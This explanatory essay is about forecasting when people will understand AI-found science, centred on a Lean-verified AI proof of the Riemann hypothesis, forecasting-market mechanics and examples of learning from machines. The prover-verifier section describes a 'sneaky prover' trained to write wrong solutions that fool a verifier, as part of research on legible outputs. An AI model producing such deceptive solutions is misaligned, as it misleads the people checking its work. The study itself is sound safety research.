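# Forecasting when AI will produce scientific understanding that humans can follow

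## What the question asks and how forecasting questions work

Forecasting when AI will produce scientific understanding that humans can follow means estimating whether, and by what date, people will understand the scientific and mathematical results that AI systems find. Understanding a result means knowing why it holds, well enough to explain it, use it in new cases and see where it fails. A result can be true, checked and useful while nobody understands it. In November 2026, for example, mathematicians used a computer to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had found the proof with the AI model Claude. Two weeks later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) predicted an "arduous" journey from the confirmed proof to "the required state of rigorous human understanding".

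Scientists were writing about this gap before AI systems could do much to widen it. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagined an oracle that always correctly predicts the outcome of a particle physics experiment, the products of a chemical reaction or the function of a protein. They argued that scientists would still want to know how the oracle arrived at its predictions. If a computer discovered the best battery material yet, it could transform energy storage, but they would not count this as understanding unless chemists could apply the principles behind the material elsewhere without a computation each time. They likewise described AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a black box that had not itself supplied understanding, though people might one day extract some from it.

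Mathematicians have a similar complaint. AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in July 2026. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago then told Fortune (2026) that one could check that the argument was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

### Finding, confirming, understanding

A single forecast can conflate several events. Suppose that in 2030 an AI system proposes a compound to protect potatoes from blight, and nobody can explain why it should work. In 2032 agronomists finish field trials in six countries, and the treated fields stay healthy. In 2039 plant biologists discover that the compound blocks an enzyme the blight organism needs to get through the wall of a leaf. They can then explain the effect to a student, and predict that the compound will protect vines from a related mould but fail against any strain that doesn't need the enzyme.

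In this example, AI found the result in 2030, the trials confirmed it in 2032, and people understood it in 2039. Farmers benefited for seven years from something no one could explain. If three careful forecasters are asked when AI will "solve" potato blight, they may answer 2030, 2032 and 2039 even though they agree on what will happen and when.

People can make the same mistake with probabilities. Suppose a forecaster in 2028 gives an 80% chance that AI finds such a compound by 2040, a 90% chance that trials confirm it by then if AI finds it, and a 50% chance that biologists understand it by then if trials confirm it. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%. Quoting the 80% as a forecast of human understanding more than doubles the forecaster's real estimate. Most disagreement about whether people will understand AI's science is about the third probability, that they understand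 a finding once it is confirmed.

A followable result is one that AI produces and that competent people can come to understand, with or without AI help in explaining it. A result still counts if the biologists of 2039 had an AI system's help, as long as they end up understanding it.

In mathematics, confirming a result and understanding it used to happen more or less together. According to *Even more on AI and math*, a proof serves both to make sure that a statement is correct and to give insight into why. Before computers, the best way to make sure was to show somebody why. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem weakened that link. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Its proof relied on a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand, which left many mathematicians uncomfortable.

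### Formal verification and Lean

Formal verification, which checks every logical step of a proof by computer, can now establish that a proof is correct without anyone understanding it. The usual tool is Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes as a programming language precise enough for a computer to verify mathematical arguments. A person or an AI system writes both the statement and its proof as code, usually building on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have written in Lean. A small core program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

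A Lean proof can still mislead people in a few ways. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard would ask about any Lean proof: does the statement in Lean mean the same as the one in ordinary mathematics, does the code compile, does it end in that theorem rather than a different one, and did it pass only because the kernel has a bug? Software can answer all but the first. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several checkers accepted the argument, including some written by third parties and in other programming languages. A mathematician has to judge whether the formal and informal statements match, but that requires understanding only the statement, not the proof. A proof can therefore be as certain as anything in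 mathematics even if humans can't follow it.

Potato blight has no equivalent of Lean. Outside mathematics, confirmation means trials and replications, which take longer and settle less.

### How a forecasting question is built

A forecaster answers a yes/no question with one probability that something will happen by a given day. A date question asks when it will happen, so the forecaster spreads probability over many dates. Forecasters usually summarise this spread by its median, the date they think the event is equally likely to come before or after.

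In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), forecasters predict the date when an AI system working independently will settle one of the Millennium Prize Problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems. In January 2025 the median among 14 forecasters was December 2033. The spread was wide, with 39% of the probability before 2030, a quarter after June 2046, and 7% after 2070. Because the question requires publication, a correct proof that no journal publishes would not count.

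The resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a question, and the resolver is the person, panel or platform that applies them. Much of a question's meaning is in these rules rather than in its title. One yes/no question on Metaculus, *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature...*, is about whether AI will manage before 2030 to turn published proofs into code that a computer can check. There is a very similar question on Manifold, a site where users write their own questions. Its creator had to decide whether a deadline of 2029 meant the start or the end of the year, and chose the end. The creator also had to define "arbitrary proofs", settled on at least 75% of the proofs posted that year in the mathematics sections of the preprint server arXiv, and took on the role of resolver. With a different deadline, definition or resolver, the same events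 could lead to a different answer.

Traders sometimes notice that a question's criteria are loose only after they have bet. On Manifold's *Neural Nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem by the end of 2025*, one trader staked 1,000 units of play money on "no" and then called it a bad bet, having no idea how significant a breakthrough had to be. Questions about "understanding" can have the same problem, since the word is at least as vague as "breakthrough".

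Each question also has a closing date, after which it takes no more forecasts. Resolvers can annul a question, which means they withdraw it without an answer, leave its forecasts unscored and return any bets. The rules sometimes specify annulment in advance. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* offers human effort, an AI model and a collaboration as answers, and is annulled if no verified proof appears in time. Traders could not bet that no proof would appear, so the prices reflected only who they expected to find a proof if somebody did.

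### Markets, crowds and scores

On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade on forecasting questions with real money. A "yes" share pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. A "no" share pays $1 in the opposite case. These estimates are rough, because prices can differ from probabilities. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a "yes" share in the range from $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents while a "no" share cost 37.3 cents. Exactly one of the two would pay, so their probabilities must add up to 100%, but their prices added up to 105.6 cents.

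Such markets exist for mathematics. Kalshi has one on P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the price of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week of the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low and the jump was an overreaction.

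Manifold works like these markets, except that traders stake play money and their reputation instead of cash. Opening a question there is easy, so it has questions on matters that no real-money exchange would list.

Metaculus users state probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them into a crowd forecast. The method of combining them can noticeably change the result. On the question about converting proofs into checkable form, an old tally of 127 forecasters had a median of 85%, which Metaculus displayed, but a mean of 74.8%, because a minority of forecasters were much more doubtful.

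The share of questions a forecaster gets right is a poor measure of skill, as the blog Astral Codex Ten points out, because it depends on how hard the questions are. Someone who only predicts that the sun will rise the next day will always be right. The common alternative is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

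Because the Brier score squares the error, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25, the same as always answering 50%. Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so they are most informative when people forecast the same ones. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can be measured only over many settled questions. Forecasts can't be scored until the question is settled, so a question about what people will understand in 2040 gives forecasters no feedback for a long time.

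### Is there a live question on human understanding?

A search of Metaculus and Manifold in early December 2026 found no question directly about whether humans will understand the science that AI produces, and so no current forecast of it, though either site may have one under an unexpected title. The most likely place to find one was Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions about the world five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The closest questions in the series are *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024), which stood at 11% among 44 forecasters in November 2025, and *Five years after AGI, will quantum gravity be solved?* (Metaculus, 2024), which stood at 20% among 36 forecasters in December 2025. The closest question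 on Manifold is *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"...*, which has a deadline at the end of 2030 and stood at 70% in February 2026. It is about whether people can follow an AI model's reasoning, not whether they can understand its discoveries.

Even a well-worded addition to the series would have a problem with dates. The questions on philosophical competence and quantum gravity both close on 1 January 2036. A 2026 crowd forecast on Metaculus put the median date for the first general AI system at 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. By that forecast, there is nearly a 50% chance that the five-year mark will fall after the questions close. The post that launched the series, *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, asked forecasters to write out their reasoning on long-range questions, because they have less of a track record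 on these than on short-range ones. It also invited users to fill gaps in the question set.

Without a crowd forecast to start from, people tend to have one of three expectations. Some expect readable explanations to follow soon after AI's results. Others expect the results to outpace human understanding, as in chess, where, according to Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, engines often play too far beyond the best grandmasters for anyone to follow fully. Still others think the date depends on human effort because, as Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy*, the hard work in mathematics is often making sense of results that already exist. Choosing among these expectations depends on what counts as understanding, whether anyone can forecast so far ahead, and what a market probability on such a question means.

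## The Riemann hypothesis proof that computers have checked and people do not yet understand

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from a well-understood set. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this matters because it puts the tightest possible limit on the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number. For example, about 37.6 billion primes lie below a trillion, and the standard estimate misses by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis holds, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number, which is a million in this example.

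On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters at the time still expected one around 2035, as Mowshowitz shows. Alpöge posted an archive of Lean code and a four-page note that announced the result but did not contain the proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines in the archive. The archive also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same statement to a larger family of functions.

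Mathematicians are normally the first to understand the theorems they prove, but Alpöge, the human discoverer of this proof, could not explain all of it when it came out. He wrote that he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he describes steering the work towards the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### How people checked it

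Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually need months to check an important proof, but this one took about a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a joint statement, endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the Mathlib library. The communities worked through Buzzard's four questions.

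The formal statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement in Mathlib well over a year before the announcement, so nobody could have worded it to suit this proof. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported proof file. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

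The volunteers checked the proof last. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The volunteers ran these checks on an inert export so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated much of this checking on his university's servers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that an independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors. The theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

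Strange code in the archive does not threaten the result. The audit *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) concerns conditions in the code that everything satisfies. Such a condition might make a lemma pointless, but it can't make the final theorem false, because that theorem uses only Mathlib's definitions and the kernel has checked every step of its proof.

Alpöge and Claude have proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, would reserve the word "proof" for arguments that give people insight, but that choice of word doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true.

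None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. A kernel treats routine algebra the same way as the idea on which the whole proof depends. Someone who reads "no errors" at the end of the run does not learn which of the 1.5 million declarations contain the new idea, or whether it would work on another problem. The original code included little explanation either. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, only one of the files contained any comments. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to the work that will help explain the proof's new ideas.

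### How long is the proof?

Alpöge's note gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages, and he called it inappropriate to post something so unreadable. Three days later he said this had been a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as writing "I find big number extremely hilarious" and explaining that, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, he had gone for length. Landymore puts the real figure at 60,000 pages but doesn't quote Alpöge on it. Imperatrice (2026), in *« C’était une blague »*, reports that Alpöge also conceded that his code was full of junk.

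Neither page count is a good measure of how hard the argument is to understand, because an AI system can expand a proof to any length someone asks for. The amount of code is a better measure, but it also depended heavily on how Alpöge and Claude wrote the code.

Volunteers who tried to trim the archive found little they could simply delete. Jay reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code. The rest built mathematical tools for it, many of them established results that nobody had yet put into Lean. Software that deleted everything the final theorems did not use could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The proof depended on most of the code, though often in a roundabout way, so shortening it meant rewriting it.

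On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posted such a rewrite. It proves the same five theorems in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000 lines that includes documentation and guidance for people. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, but the new version compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer. Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day, and six kernels accepted it. Alpöge had expected the proof to shrink, and within five days the shortest version was less than 0.5% of the original length.

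Jay estimates that the compact edition would make a written proof of under 1,300 pages. This assumes that the original's 14.7 million lines correspond to 250,000 pages, a figure that Alpöge called a joke, or about 59 lines to a page. Using Landymore's figure of 60,000 pages instead gives 245 lines to a page and about 310 pages for the compact edition. Both estimates also assume that a line of tightly written code takes no more explaining than a line of the original, which is unlikely.

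The two editions show another problem with using length to forecast understanding. The edition meant for people is about four times as long as the one meant to be short. A forecaster who tracked only the line count would have concluded that almost all the progress came in the first week and that the readable edition was a step backwards.

### What mathematicians understand so far

Torres recounts that on the day of the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. He put first a proof about the Euler equations for fluids, which people could read, and second a readable but incomplete argument about the related Navier–Stokes equations. He put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. On a first look, Tao saw that it drew on much of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a broad set of links between number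 theory and the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it used most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of that mathematics well, so the proof would be slow to absorb even if a person had written it.

People worked out the overall plan quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into three steps:

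1. The proof establishes an upper bound on certain sums over the primes, which measure how far the primes depart from their expected distribution. For a number *x*, the bound is only slightly larger than the square root of *x*. It holds throughout certain long stretches of numbers, from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), and such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. If *Y* is a million, the stretch runs from a million to a billion.
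2. A zero to the right of the critical line would make these sums break the bound somewhere in such a stretch. Since they never do, there are no zeros to the right of the line.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so a zero on the left would have a mirror image on the right. There are none on the right, so every zero is on the line.

The guide describes the second and third steps as well understood. Lean can check them separately by assuming the bound from the first step. Almost all the difficulty is in proving that bound. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, a technique for building one highly symmetric function out of another. The chain has about as many lifts as the square root of *x*, so a bound at a trillion takes roughly a million. Claude suggested this length. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge picked it out as the one line that would make mathematicians "fall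 out of their chairs".

The written accounts stop at the same point. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which plays the role of the bound in the first step, and from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but does not prove any of them outright. A reader can see how the Riemann hypothesis follows from those thirteen statements, but has to rely on Lean for proof of the statements themselves.

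On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a shorter derivation that builds on the Lean proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. Holtz expresses the remaining arithmetic estimate more cleanly, but states that the paper does not derive one bound it needs. After twelve days, mathematicians had good accounts of why the bound implies the hypothesis, which is the easier part, but much weaker accounts of why the bound holds.

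Another preprint from late November has a more ambitious title, *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A complete written proof would let mathematicians study the argument without learning Lean. The paper cites a 29 November preprint by the AI company Axiom Math on the extended Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a further family of zeta functions. Applying a method to new cases is one sign of understanding it, but Axiom Math's extension came only nine days after the announcement and may owe more to the company's AI systems than to anyone's grasp of the original argument.

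Mathematicians want to understand the proof. Hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

### The Clay prize as a test of understanding

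The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, so the Clay Mathematics Institute will have to decide whether to award its prize. The main conditions for the prize are that the solver publishes the solution in a recognised outlet, at least two years then pass, and the mathematical community broadly accepts the result.

When the institute wrote these rules, mathematicians rarely accepted a hard proof without understanding it, but Lean has changed that. On the day of the announcement, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it, and the joint statement came a day later. If "broad acceptance" meant only agreement that the hypothesis is true, the proof would arguably have met that condition within a week.

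The Clay Mathematics Institute ruled out that reading in its statement of 4 December. It acknowledged that the rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but held that their principles, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", remain valid. It also described rigorous human understanding as a "required state". Lean has settled that the proof is correct, but people still need to understand it well enough for their acceptance to rest on that understanding.

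A forecasting question can therefore use the prize as its resolution criterion. "Will the Clay Mathematics Institute award the prize for the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2032?" has a clear yes or no answer, and the institute takes expert advice and has a reputation to protect. The forecaster does not need to define understanding, because the institute has to judge it. By contrast, the Metaculus question about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems requires only a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, and referees might approve a paper largely because Lean has checked the theorem.

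The prize is a late sign of understanding, though. If a journal publishes the proof in June 2027, the institute can't award the prize before June 2029, even if every number theorist understands the argument by then. A question about whether the institute will award the prize by the end of 2028 would already be almost certain to resolve "no", since a "yes" would require publication by the end of 2026.

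An award depends on things besides understanding. The rules cover who gets credit, which may be hard to settle when an AI system did much of the work. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that specialists broadly understand the proof by the end of 2032, and a 70% chance that, if they do, the institute has also awarded the prize by then. The chance of both is 42%, which is also the chance of an award if the institute never pays for a proof that specialists don't understand. Someone who read the 42% as the chance of understanding would be 18 points too low.

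The institute had faced a similar decision in September, after OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled", called the prize process "deliberately unhurried" and expressed hope for "waves of new human understanding". By December the institute was less cautious about the result, describing the Riemann proof as formally verified, but it now required understanding instead of only hoping for it.

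OpenAI's proof came with a written version as well as a Lean one. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in October and found that they did not correspond. The Lean check therefore did not show that the written argument was correct, and having a written version may not have brought the proof closer to a prize. The same could happen with the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem will already be beyond doubt when someone writes out the whole proof for people, but mathematicians will still have to check that the written argument proves it.

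## The view that readable explanations will follow soon after AI's results

People who hold this view see the Lean version of the Riemann proof as a first draft. They expect that within months, or at most a few years, mathematicians and AI systems will turn it and most results like it into explanations that specialists can follow. Kohli (2026), who leads scientific work at Google DeepMind, is similarly hopeful about science in general. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, he compares AI to a telescope "delivering new levels of understanding". Supporters can cite a general argument that people can understand anything that has an explanation, and cases in which people have already learned from machines.

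### Deutsch's argument from universality

The general argument comes from David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing. Deutsch told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". In Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, and in the book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch gives reasons that come down to four steps:

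1. The brain is a universal computer. With enough time and memory, it could run any program that any other computer can run.
2. The only hardware limits on human thought are therefore speed and memory.
3. People can extend both with tools. They have long done so with pencil and paper, and if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
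4. Nothing else about the brain puts an explanation permanently out of reach.

If Deutsch is right, people can understand any explanation an AI system finds, though the system might find it sooner than they would.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's reply that computers can make up for any shortage of speed or memory. If Rees means some other kind of obstacle, Deutsch thinks he is in effect claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch likens to appealing to the supernatural.

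Several people in that discussion object that running a program is not the same as understanding it. One points out that a person with unlimited paper and time could compute a value of the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function and still have nothing to say about the answer. Another accepts that someone with an augmented brain might come to understand anything, but doubts that they could explain it to their present self, any more than an adult can explain semiconductor physics to a child in kindergarten. These objections show that the universality of computation isn't enough to establish that people can understand every explanation, though they don't show that any explanation is beyond people.

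A bigger problem for forecasters is that the argument includes no dates. Patel doubted that people could expand the speed and memory of their brains easily or without limit, and a forecast for 2035 has to assume brains much like today's. People also don't learn everything they can. Deutsch's example is the writer Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents it, but Deutsch says Hall will never want it enough to do the work of learning it.

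The same could happen with a proof. Suppose a number theorist needs ten minutes to understand each line of Lean and works 2,000 hours a year. Reading the original Riemann archive of 17.4 million lines would take about 1,450 years, and reading the compact edition of 76,000 lines would take a little over six. These figures are only illustrative, since a real reader would skip routine lines and spend longer on dense ones. But Deutsch's argument applies equally to both versions, even though a person could finish only the compact one.

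### What physicists have learned from machine-designed experiments

The best evidence that people can learn from such results comes from the physicist Mario Krenn, whose programs design experiments. Krenn and Champion (2026) argue in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that whenever a machine answers a question people cannot, its solution must contain ideas people can learn from.

One of Krenn's programs searched for ways to entangle photons, which means linking them so that measurements on them agree more closely than their separate states could explain. As Krenn and colleagues recount, the search turned up an arrangement with considerably more entanglement than they expected. In 2017 they published the principle behind it, which they called entanglement by path identity. In its simplest form, it works like this:

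1. A laser shines on a crystal, which occasionally turns a laser photon into a pair of new photons. One leaves along path A and the other along path B.
2. A second crystal stands further along, positioned so that its pairs leave along exactly the same two paths. The laser is weak enough that the crystals rarely produce more than one pair at a time.
3. When a pair reaches the detectors, nothing in the apparatus reveals which crystal it came from. Quantum mechanics then describes the pair as a superposition, or combination, of the two possibilities.
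4. Between the crystals, a device changes some property of the photons passing through it from 0 to 1. A pair from the first crystal therefore arrives as 1 and 1, and a pair from the second as 0 and 0.
5. The combined state is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Neither photon has a definite value before somebody measures it, but the two values always match, so the photons are entangled.

A physicist who knows why this works can extend it without running the program again. Adding a third crystal and another device that raises the value by one gives (|00⟩ + |11⟩ + |22⟩)/√3, a richer form of entanglement with three possible values. The physicists had confirmed that the machine's design worked, and they could also explain it and use it in new cases.

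Krenn and Champion report that understanding a computer-designed solution usually took weeks and could be extremely hard. In 2021, Krenn's group introduced Theseus, a program built to shorten this process. Theseus represents an experiment as a graph, with points for photon paths and lines for the crystals that send pairs of photons along those paths. It then removes every line the experiment doesn't need. Physicists can usually understand the remaining graph immediately.

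In one case, Theseus found a way to produce heralded entanglement, in which a signal indicates that the entangled photons are ready. The solution was for photons with two possible values, but the group saw at once why it worked and extended it to photons with more values. The wait for understanding had fallen from weeks to almost nothing because the group had designed the software to produce simple answers. This strongly supports the view, at least in fields where a simple diagram can capture everything important about a solution.

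Physicists took longer to understand AI's designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used AI to find more than 50 designs that outperform the planned next generation of detectors under realistic constraints. They write that they could make sense of designs that had at first seemed unorthodox. According to a 2025 article in Quanta, one design sent light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it left the instrument. Adhikari's team needed months to work out that the ring probably reduced quantum noise, through a principle that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier. The three physicists published the whole collection hoping it would lead to surprising new techniques, which suggests that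 they had not yet extracted all of its ideas.

People can also learn from an AI system's mistakes. Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi were stuck on the jamming problem, which concerns materials that suddenly turn rigid while remaining disordered, and asked Claude for a solution. In *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*, Lee (2026) reports that Claude's proof had many errors but took a promising approach. The two physicists pursued it and reached a surprisingly simple solution. Because they worked out the final argument themselves, they did not have to wait for someone to explain it.

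### Teaching grandmasters and training AI to write clearly

Krenn's group studied designs they could inspect piece by piece. A neural network is harder to learn from because its knowledge is spread across millions of numbers. The chess program AlphaZero is a good test because it learned by playing against itself, not from human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach those concepts to four grandmasters.

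Researchers first identified patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to ways of choosing a move. They kept a pattern only if it was uncommon in human play and if a second network could learn it from example positions. Four grandmasters then solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and solved new positions that involved the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, though some improved much more than others.

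The study had only four players, so it shows that people can sometimes learn from a network, but not how often. Practice with unusual positions may account for some of the improvement. The grandmasters also learned from moves rather than explanations in words. A player can choose better moves without being able to tell a student why they are better, and would then understand the concept only partly.

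Another approach is to train the AI system itself to write solutions that people can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems, using three roles:

- A small model, the verifier, learns to judge whether a solution is correct.
- A larger model, the helpful prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
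- A sneaky prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier also accepts.

The researchers repeated the training in rounds, so that the verifier learned from the sneaky prover's misleading solutions and the helpful prover had to convince a verifier that was harder to fool. They then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the verifier used in training was only a small model.

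Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check. Training it to be both correct and easy to check kept its solutions readable, but improved accuracy only about half as much. If the same trade-off applied to research, developers competing for results might choose the less readable system.

One possible way around that trade-off is to find the proof first and rewrite it afterwards, as Sernau's team did with the readable edition of the Riemann proof. Rewriting a finished proof doesn't have to make a system worse at finding proofs, and Lean can check that the rewrite still proves the same theorem.

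### Short proofs, and a long one that may become short

Some AI results are readable from the start. In an earlier paper on the zeta function, Claude proved that at least two thirds of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie on the critical line and are simple (not repeated). The previous record was five twelfths. The paper came with a Lean proof, but it also showed number theorists where the new idea was. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery proved a similar result by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Claude replaced that assumption with an inequality about matrices, so a specialist who knows Montgomery's argument can go straight to the step that changed.

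The invariant subspace problem is a more famous example. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a smaller space inside it that the operator never moves points out of. When a globe spins, for instance, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem is set in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles. For decades mathematicians asked whether every operator on such a space, if there is a limit to how much it can stretch points, has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

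On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a paper by Claude that resolves the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), three independent kernels accepted the Lean version of the proof, and its formal statement matches the original problem. One of those kernels checked 56,579 declarations, and the Riemann proof had required about 26 times as many.

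The audit also notes that Anthropic researchers had read the paper, confirmed it, and improved its presentation, so a few people could already follow the argument when the public heard of it. It is too early to know whether other mathematicians can use the construction to settle related problems, which would be better evidence of understanding than following five pages.

In the announcement of the Riemann proof, Alpöge predicted that others would simplify it massively, probably straight away, and that short arguments would follow fairly quickly. He also suspected that he had made strange and unnecessary choices in the proof. Landymore quotes a later post in which Alpöge wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

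The evidence so far supports part of this prediction. Sernau has shortened the code, and Holtz has simplified some of the mathematics. Holtz needs a bound only on an average of sums over primes, taken at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, instead of a bound at every point of a long stretch of numbers. There are only a thousand fourth powers up to a trillion. Holtz shows that a zero off the critical line would still have a detectable effect at these points.

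These simplifications have mostly affected the code and the part of the argument that number theorists already understood best. Proving the bound is still the hard part. Rubinstein has worked through the simplest case of the construction in full, which gives readers a smaller example to study before the general one. Mathematicians often begin to understand a difficult proof this way, but it does not show how long understanding the rest will take.

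### Are these the easy cases?

Most of these examples had an advantage that other results may lack. Krenn works in a field where a short diagram can represent an entire experiment. Before showing any concepts to grandmasters, Schut and colleagues removed those that a second network could not learn. Kirchner and colleagues used school mathematics problems, whose solutions people could already understand. The invariant subspace problem needed only one counterexample, whereas the Riemann proof had to rule out every possible zero off the critical line.

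The way researchers collect examples can also make understanding look easier than it is. For their 2022 paper, Krenn and colleagues asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them reach new understanding. In one example, simulations of ammonia under high pressure found a crystal with alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ instead of the expected NH₃. Chemists recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, in which hydrogen nuclei move from some molecules to others, and they can now apply the idea without a simulation. This example shows that people can learn a general principle from a surprising computer result. But because the researchers asked for successes, we can't tell from their examples how many surprising results nobody has explained.

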